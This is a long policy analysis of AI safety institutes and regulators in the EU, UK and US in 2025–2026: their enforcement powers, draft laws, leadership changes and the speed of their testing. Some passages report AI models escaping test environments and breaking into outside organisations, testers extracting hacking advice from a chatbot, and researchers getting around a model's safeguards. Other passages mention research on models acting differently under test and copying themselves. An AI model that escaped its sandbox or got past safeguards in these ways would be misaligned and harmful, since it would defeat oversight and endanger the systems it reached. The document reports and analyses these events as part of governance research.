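The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice fills in the detail. The AI Office began the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, universities and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups, published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments on each.

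The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The Commission and the member states endorsed it on 1 August. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

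The drafters finished the code in a little over nine months, although they had to satisfy far more people than NIST did for its guideline on misuse, which is still unfinished after 28 months. The legal deadline probably explains much of the difference in speed. The drafters missed it, but they could not delay the work for a year when companies would soon have to obey the Act with or without a code. Companies also had a strong reason to take part, because the code would affect how the Commission judged them.

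The code leaves much of the testing to the companies, which can use outside evaluators to show that they comply. The AI Office then had to work out who counts as a suitable evaluator, and it published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission). It has since asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*). European law thus required evaluations before officials had settled how evaluators should carry them out.

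### Four months of enforcement

Companies' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out the Commission's enforcement powers article by article, and they form a rough sequence.

1. The office asks a company for documents and information (Article 91).
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it (Article 92). It first has to consult a board of member states' representatives.
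3. It can ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. The Commission can impose a fine (Article 101). The company has a right to be heard beforehand and can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before their release, which no British or American institute can require.

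The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

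The summer's hacking incidents were a harder test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. According to a Euronews story summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round, because Bloomberg dates them to October.

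On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still at the first step. This is slower than producing a test report. However, an investigation that could end in a fine of hundreds of millions of euros has to survive an appeal, and this would be the Commission's first under these rules.

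The Commission's powers may also not cover the incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of hacks happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers quoted in October doubted it. A voluntary institute can ask about anything, including a model that a company never plans to sell, but the company can refuse to answer.

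Europe also gained its powers before it had the capacity to use them fully. The office can order a company to give it access to a model, but it has few people to test the model. In July 2026 the European Commission promised in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to improve the EU's ability to evaluate frontier models before release. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the extra capacity should be operational by 2027.

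The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in September 2026, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA has none of the AI Office's powers over developers, and those powers were not in force for most of the three months. Still, being in the bloc with the strictest AI law did not get the agency early access.

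### Britain's promised statute

In May 2024, within months of the institute's launch, the British House of Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get some models for testing before release, despite developers' agreement at Bletchley Park (Computer Weekly). The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, and to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed (Wired-Gov).

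Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The science department reportedly wanted its bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the safety institute into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. In its reply to the science committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said it would soon consult on proposals and promised to put the safety institute on a statutory footing.

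According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the promised statute was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. It would have protected the institute from ministers but would not have let it demand models from anyone. The institute might also have worked more slowly at first as an arm's-length body.

The bill has not followed. In February 2025 the technology secretary announced the institute's new name at a security conference, then wrote to the science committee's chair about it ten days later (Kyle 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). Parliament had no say because no act fixed the institute's name or purpose. In April 2026 Narayan explained that the government wanted to regulate nearly all AI according to how people use it, while the institute built up evidence about the risks (Narayan 2026, *Artificial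 Intelligence*).

Pressure for a law grew after the summer's incidents. On 4 September 2026 the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan, by then minister for AI, whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new statutory requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government's measures included £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a cyber-security bill. They did not include a statute for the institute or a duty on developers to share their models.

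Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated regulation. The committee wanted a new AI law and, in the words of Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, an oversight body "with teeth". The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress, so the body might have little to do with testing frontier models.

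The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identifies ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, require incident reports and halt a release. The committee credits voluntary cooperation for the institute's work so far and wants to protect it. But it notes that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, so the institute could remain an adviser while someone else held the powers.

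A statute could also set out the institute's duties to Parliament. In September the same committee's chair complained that a request to meet the institute had still not been confirmed after almost two months (Business and Trade Committee (2026)). A legal duty to report every year would take up some staff time, but MPs would no longer have to rely on the director being free to meet them.

### Two American bills

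The US centre has neither powers nor legal protection. Its long list of tasks comes from the executive branch, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. Two proposals from 2026 would change this to different degrees.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the narrower of the two, would write the centre and its responsibilities into law, but companies would still choose whether to cooperate. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would raise the centre's authorised budget somewhat and let it hire a limited number of experts outside the usual personnel rules. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit and then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

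Codifying the centre in law would mainly help it plan and recruit. Transformer suggests that the stability could attract more talent, which seems plausible for a body whose staff have been through job cuts and a hiring freeze. It would also make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, though a law can't make a president take the centre's findings seriously. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the administration has since given it a different name.

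The committee vote is the bill's latest reported step. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters have a few weeks left before they would have to reintroduce it.

The draft Great American AI Act is much broader. Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the 269-page text on 4 June to gather comments before introducing it (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). They would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, so the compulsion is weaker than in Europe.

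If the centre licensed private auditors, they could take over routine tests and leave its staff free for the hardest ones. But its staff would have to write the licensing criteria, assess applicants, check the auditors' work and deal with complaints from rejected applicants. With 20 to 30 employees, the centre could easily end up testing fewer models than it does now, at least for the first year or two.

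Opponents objected mainly to a clause that would block many state AI laws for three years, and said little about the centre. Leading House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Transformer judged that the clause had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress, and the draft's sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. The draft also competes with dozens of AI bills that members of both chambers had introduced by mid-September (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp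 Down On AI Harms*.

| Body or proposal | Power over companies | Who could abolish or redirect it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Information, access, changes, fines | The Commission could reorganise it; ending its duties needs a new law | Powers in force since August; information requests sent |
| UK institute | None | Ministers | No statute |
| British plan of 2024 | Would make existing commitments binding | Parliament | No bill |
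| US centre | None | The administration | No statute |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | None | Congress | Approved by a House committee in June |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Compulsory audits by licensed private firms | Congress | Discussion draft |

### Voluntary and compulsory access

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that it is faster than legislation. The British government had a promise of access from leading companies seven weeks after it announced its taskforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. By then the UK institute had been testing models for over two years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Act covers everything from chatbots to medical devices and a promise of access is not the same as a test. But a government that had waited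 for a law before testing would have missed several generations of models.

Goodwill also gets an institute help that is hard to require in a legal order. Developers have turned off safeguards for the British testers and fixed weaknesses that the testers reported. A company that feared a fine might provide only what the law required, as late as it allowed, and tell its engineers to say nothing more. The extent to which this would happen is uncertain. The AI Office's dealings with companies were friendly before August, even though everyone knew that the powers were coming, and it is too early to tell whether the formal requests have damaged those relationships.

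A company or another government can withdraw voluntary access just when a new model makes it most valuable. This happened in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute. The institute's good relations with both companies did not prevent this, and its access returned because the White House reversed its position. The AI Office had a milder version of the same problem when companies volunteered inadequate documents, but it could then require answers, which the UK institute could not have done.

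A British power to demand models might not have solved the problem in September. The business committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Under that rule, a company facing a conflicting request from the White House might have delayed its British release. The delay would have protected the public from an untested model, but also kept the model from British hospitals, banks and security teams. The EU has a much larger market to bargain with, but the Commission has not yet forced an unwilling developer to hand over a model, so nobody knows how long that would take.

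An institute could also keep voluntary access as the normal route and hold a legal power in reserve. Developers would know that refusing would bring a formal demand, and testers could keep working informally with those that cooperated. The reserve power would need deadlines of days, because one that took four months to use would be too slow to help before a release. It would probably work best if a separate regulator held it, so that engineers describing a model's flaws to the institute would not be talking to the people who set the fine. In 2024 the science committee suggested naming developers that withhold their models. This would need no legislation, and ministers could have tried it in September, although naming two companies for doing what Britain's closest ally had asked would have been awkward.

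## Political control and changes of leadership

Britain's taskforce got an early promise of access to models because the prime minister could ask the companies directly. But a body that relies on one powerful politician also depends on what that politician, or a successor, wants from it. Neither Parliament nor Congress has set the institutes' duties in law, so the British and American governments can redirect them without a legislative vote.

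Some ways of redirecting an institute work faster than others. Replacing the director takes days, although tests already under way usually continue. A new mandate takes months to have much effect, as staff choose different models and risks to study. A new reporting line changes whose requests staff answer first. Control over publication can hold back finished work, as happened with the US centre's model reports in June 2026.

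### New names and new mandates

The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025). In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the centre's new mandate and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the centre had only ever issued voluntary guidance. The US Department of Commerce also told the centre to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in adversaries' AI, assess the adoption of foreign AI, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

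Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie thought the core mission would continue, while Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The centre's later work partly supports both views. Its staff kept testing for cyber risks, and two people familiar with its role told Transformer in 2026 that work on frontier models had continued much as under Biden. The published evaluations changed more, since most now assess Chinese models.

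Britain's institute changed less when "security" replaced "safety" in its name in February 2025. Kyle, then technology secretary, told the science committee's chair that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other government programmes covered. He also created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. A minister close to an institute can quickly add a team or a priority.

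Most of the testing stayed the same. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start", as Sims reported in a security trade magazine. His claim is mostly fair, given what the institute was already testing in 2024. Kyle also kept within its remit the possibility that AI systems themselves could become dangerous. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes research on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test and a 2025 study of how chatbots sway political opinions, neither of which fits a narrow idea of security.

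The closer ties with defence worried some critics. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships, which the institute could hardly accept in full because it relies on companies' goodwill for access.

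The US centre's second renaming, in autumn 2026, was part of a government-wide campaign and reveals little about the administration's plans for the centre. Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) described the "SI" label as an effort to shift the narrative about AI. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump announced the label while backing industry self-regulation.

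### Changes at the top of the US centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Transformer reported that the White House removed him after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the secretary of war had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

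*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. Neither describes anyone questioning his expertise.

The department's next choice, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He was advising the deputy commerce secretary just before he moved to the centre, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after about three months in the job.

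A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, however, the department's spokesman had introduced Fall to Mitchell as "the next Director", without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the centre still had none.

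Being inside NIST helped the centre at this point, because the head of its parent agency could step in immediately. Testing continued, and three days after the department confirmed Fall's departure, the centre and the UK institute published their joint results for Kimi K3. A leadership vacancy probably does less harm to testing than to decisions that testers can't make themselves, such as signing an agreement with a developer, opening new posts or arguing for a larger budget.

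### Reporting to the White House

By June 2026 several people in the White House had more say over AI policy than the centre's director. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described some of them. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had helped reopen contact with Anthropic after the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised concerns about what its Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was holding his own technical meetings and had clashed with Bessent.

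Outsiders adjusted to this. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) addressed its appeal for publication to the White House and only copied in Lutnick, whose department contains the centre.

The centre's staff were then asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the two former officials whom ABC News cited in November. This could save time, because a warning about a model would no longer have to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department to reach the president's advisers. But the Commerce Department would still control the centre's budget and appointments, so if its instructions conflicted with the White House's, staff could lose time working out which to follow. Informal instructions may also leave no record for Congress to examine.

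Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. Supporters hoped for more prominence and money.

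The critics have the better evidence so far. The administration has already halted the centre's model reports and, according to Transformer, the White House removed the centre's director, though nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Extra money is still uncertain. The administration requested $27 million months before the reported change, and Congress has not approved it.

The centre shows little sign of greater prominence either. When asked about it, the White House did not answer specific questions, but pointed to Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

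ABC News compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. That agency also belongs to a cabinet department, and the president appoints its head, so a testing body can publish its results while under a president's authority. But acts of Congress set the road-safety agency's duties, and the US centre will have no such protection unless one of the bills to write it into law passes.

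### Downing Street and GCHQ

In Britain, the institute's connections to the top of government have mostly come from people moving between jobs or holding two at once. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she answered directly to Keir Starmer and the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her advice could reach the prime minister without passing through layers of officials, but the institute no longer had a full-time chief technology officer. Her work as adviser also covered economic growth, so she was helping the government promote AI while still working for the institute that looked for its dangers.

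The founding director, Ollie Ilott, was promoted the same month. His government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "AI opportunities" and the institute among his new responsibilities. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director in September. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked.

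Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted Beaumont's arrival as a shift from safety towards defence. The appointment probably did bring the institute closer to the intelligence agencies, but the Trends Report it published that December still covered a safety question, models' ability to copy themselves. According to The Star, the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It had withheld sensitive results before Beaumont arrived, so having a director from an intelligence agency can't be the main reason for this secrecy.

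A reshuffle that autumn also brought in a new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and gave responsibility for the institute to Kanishka Narayan. None of these changes left an obvious gap in output. The institute published test results for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and the Trends Report a month later.

Hogarth, meanwhile, was still chair in late 2026, more than two years after the Conservative government that appointed him lost power. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists three successive appointments. The first ran for 18 months from June 2023, the second for less than two months, and the third for ten months from 10 February 2025, four days before Kyle announced the institute's new name. Ministers could have replaced Hogarth quietly by letting any of these terms expire.

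### The move to the centre of government

In 2026 the Burnham government scrapped the science department and gave responsibility for the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a move the Cabinet Office announced in July. Narayan, by then minister for AI, gained the right to attend Cabinet. The institute is probably closer to the prime minister's staff than it has been since Rishi Sunak left office.

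It is also now part of the same office as Burnham's AI Taskforce, whose job is to use AI to increase growth and improve public services. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would run the taskforce. An advantage of this arrangement is that a warning about a model could reach officials before they install it in hospitals or tax offices. But the same officials might not welcome a finding that delays their plans.

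The institute's leadership changed again within weeks of the move. Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and had led the work to set up the institute, according to his Oxford Martin School biography, *Henry de Zoete*. He had also been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, which makes him an unlikely Labour appointment. However, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that Starmer's government had already brought him back in March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment.

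UKTN described the new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, as joining the organisation, but a government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that Burnikell had been head of safety at the 2023 taskforce and had since held several senior posts at the institute. Both people now running the institute had therefore helped to create it.

Leung gave up both of her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and the government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser. The institute can still get the prime minister's attention without an adviser. In late November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham, and Downing Street published their letter the next day.

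The changes came at a bad time, between the institute's testing accident in July and the White House's request that American companies withhold new models from it. Even so, most testing had resumed by 1 October. The handover may partly explain why the institute was slow to reply to the Business and Trade Committee, whose request for a meeting came before de Zoete took charge.

### Which design withstood political change better

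The table lists the heads of both bodies, leaving out anyone who stood in at the US centre between Kelly and Burns.

| Body | Head | In post | How the job ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to early 2025 | Resigned after the change of president |
| US centre | Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Removed |
| US centre | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
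| US centre | Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still in post in November |
| UK institute | Ollie Ilott | 2023 to September 2025 | Promoted |
| UK institute | Adam Beaumont (interim) | September 2025 to August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ |
| UK institute | Henry de Zoete | Since August 2026 | Still in post in November |

The UK institute has had three directors and the US centre at least four, but the two bodies differ more clearly in how directors left and who replaced them. In the UK, Ilott and Beaumont went on to other government jobs, and their successors kept most of the programme. The US centre lost one director after an election and another within days of choosing him, and it had no permanent director for most of the second half of 2026.

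By late 2026 the British design had held up better through changes of political leadership. The institute kept its chair, its main tests and its freedom to publish when the governing party changed in 2024 and when the prime minister changed in 2026. After one change of president, the US centre had a new mandate and less control over its reports.

The British institute has had an easier time politically than the American centre. Labour came to power planning to strengthen the institute in law. Trump's administration was suspicious of AI regulation and quarrelled with one of the main companies whose models the centre tests. A free-standing American office might not have survived such conditions.

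National differences also matter, and they have little to do with whether an institute is a new unit or part of an older agency. A new American president replaces thousands of officials, while most British civil servants stay whichever party wins. Most leading AI developers are also American, so a damaging finding from the US centre can hurt companies that the president wants to promote. British ministers have fewer such companies to protect.

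Japan's institute, like the American one, is inside an older agency, but it has grown since Fumio Kishida announced it, and Sanae Takaichi wants to expand it further. This suggests that a government's attitude matters more than an institute's position within government, though the evidence is limited because both prime ministers came from the same party.

A new British government that disliked the institute's findings would be a harder test. The institute has no statutory basis and sits in an office that answers to the prime minister, so the government could replace its director and rewrite its mandate within a week.

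## Whether speed gives an institute influence

The argument for a fast institute is that AI capabilities advance quickly, so findings about them soon lose value, and that companies and governments decide within days or weeks whether a model should be on the market. On this view, an institute has to be fast to have influence, because one that takes longer can't affect the decision.

The idea that speed gives an institute influence holds fairly well for decisions about releasing a model, but less well for most of what institutes do. Even with releases, officials can have a finding in time and make little use of it, as the American government did in June 2026.

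### How quickly findings go out of date

Suppose a capability doubles every *T* months and an institute takes *d* months to finish a product. In that time the frontier grows by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*)

In 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months (*T* ≈ 8). At that rate, models would be able to complete cyber tasks 2^(20/8) ≈ 5.7 times as long by the end of a 20-month project, which is how long the US centre and Scale AI took to produce the chemistry benchmark DualChem.

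The eight-month doubling time was an upper bound, and the newer estimates are all shorter. The institute's own estimate from February 2026 was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

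| Time taken | Growth if *T* = 8 months | Growth if *T* = 5.7 months | Growth if *T* = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |
| 1 month | 1.09 times | 1.13 times | 1.16 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 20 months | 5.7 times | 11 times | 19 times |

Using the newest value of *T* instead of the old one barely changes the gap for a report that takes a week, but it more than triples the gap for a 20-month project. For the frontier to grow by no more than a quarter during a project, an institute would have to finish in about 0.32 × *T*, which is two and a half months at the old rate and one and a half at the newest.

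These estimates depend on how the institute measures task length. It uses the time a human expert would need for each task, which it has measured for more than a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To get a usable figure, the institute has to limit how many tokens each model may use, because without the limit the strongest models succeed too often to measure.

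The smooth curve also doesn't show that progress comes in jumps, with each new release. A finding about the strongest model can stay current for two months and then be outdated a day after a rival releases a stronger one.

Much of an institute's work doesn't fit the formula. DualChem has a maximum score, so no model can do 19 times better on it than one that already gets half the questions right, and even the best model had room to improve when Scale published the test. A finding about an open-weight model stays true for as long as people run that model, but a jailbreak may lose nearly all its practical value the day the developer blocks it. Basic security advice hardly goes out of date. In April 2026, British ministers told businesses that the defences against AI-driven attacks were the same ones they already recommended against ordinary attacks.

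### How long a release decision takes

The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks American developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The US centre assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 22 days. If a developer gave the full 30 days, a similar assessment would leave about a week for officials to read the results and for the developer to respond. But sharing is voluntary, and a developer can give the government less time.

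Even at the faster rate, the frontier grows by only about 16% in 30 days, so a finding about a new model barely goes out of date in that time. The reason to hurry before a release is the deadline itself. A report that arrives the day after a launch describes the model just as accurately, but the developer would then have to change or withdraw something that customers are using. Going out of date is a bigger problem for benchmarks and guidelines, which take months or years to produce.

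A government can also act much faster than any institute can test. In June 2026 the American government restricted a model about a day after hearing about a weakness in it. An institute can influence a decision like that only through work it has already done. Preparation probably also explains much of the British institute's speed with Mythos Preview.

### From a finding to a change

An institute can influence a developer fastest by reporting to it privately. Xander Davies, who leads a team at the UK institute that attacks models' safeguards, described the process to a reporter in The Star. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and then report back.

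Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the same work from a developer's perspective. Anthropic showed testers from both governments the scores from its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests, so that the testers could refine their attacks. It was in touch with them daily during critical phases. Anthropic found that outsiders who knew the system well could uncover more complex weaknesses, which suggests that a long relationship may matter more than how quickly any one test is done.

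The best-documented case of an institute's findings reaching ministers and agencies concerns Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The UK institute published its findings on the model six days later. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister cited those findings in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under a government security scheme and sign up for warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

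Ofcom, the communications regulator, followed on 21 April. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, linked to the institute's evaluation and told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models, in line with their security duties. Black also expected them to follow the NCSC's advice, including a recent note that was probably the one the NCSC had written with the institute. Although the institute has no legal powers, a regulator that has them was using its work within two weeks of the model's announcement.

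AISI's findings changed slightly as others repeated them. AISI had called Mythos Preview "a step up" from earlier models. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that it was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence, while Black wrote "incrementally more capable". The ministers also put the doubling time at four months, although the institute later published a figure of 4.7 months. The shorter time implies eightfold growth in a year instead of roughly sixfold. The ministers' figure may have included Mythos Preview, which beat the earlier trend.

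It is harder to say what would have happened without the institute. Anthropic's announcement was alarming enough to make governments act, and most of the advice already existed. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, published a separate warning in the Financial Times. Linklaters' *What Claude Mythos means for financial services firms* reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also told financial firms to prepare. There is no sign that they relied on the institute. Its main contribution was probably independent confirmation, which allowed ministers to tell businesses that the government had checked the model itself and was not repeating a company's marketing.

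Published findings can also reach people outside government. The Star reported that security experts widely cited the institute's Mythos results. The US centre had much less chance to influence people this way once officials told it to pause its public reports.

The evidence of influence is weakest for standards, because NIST's widely adopted risk framework is older than the US centre. The institutes' clearest success so far is that the US centre uses test software that the UK institute built, which did not require a standards committee.

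### The American restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The American response to Mythos Preview was improvised. In the days after the announcement, according to IFP, the White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank heads. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. The US centre, however, seemed to be gaining influence. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release and had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

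Trouble began over who else could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic had first given the model to 12 American companies and then to about 40 more, in consultation with security agencies. The government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly already pressing for emergency export controls.

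The June order then left the US centre without the central role in testing (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). News of the halt to the centre's public reports came a week after the order.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, the UK institute and private testers helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved the release. Officials disagreed and told Axios that the company had failed to honour the June order (*They screwed us*, 2026).

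Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested telling Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jassy did so that day.

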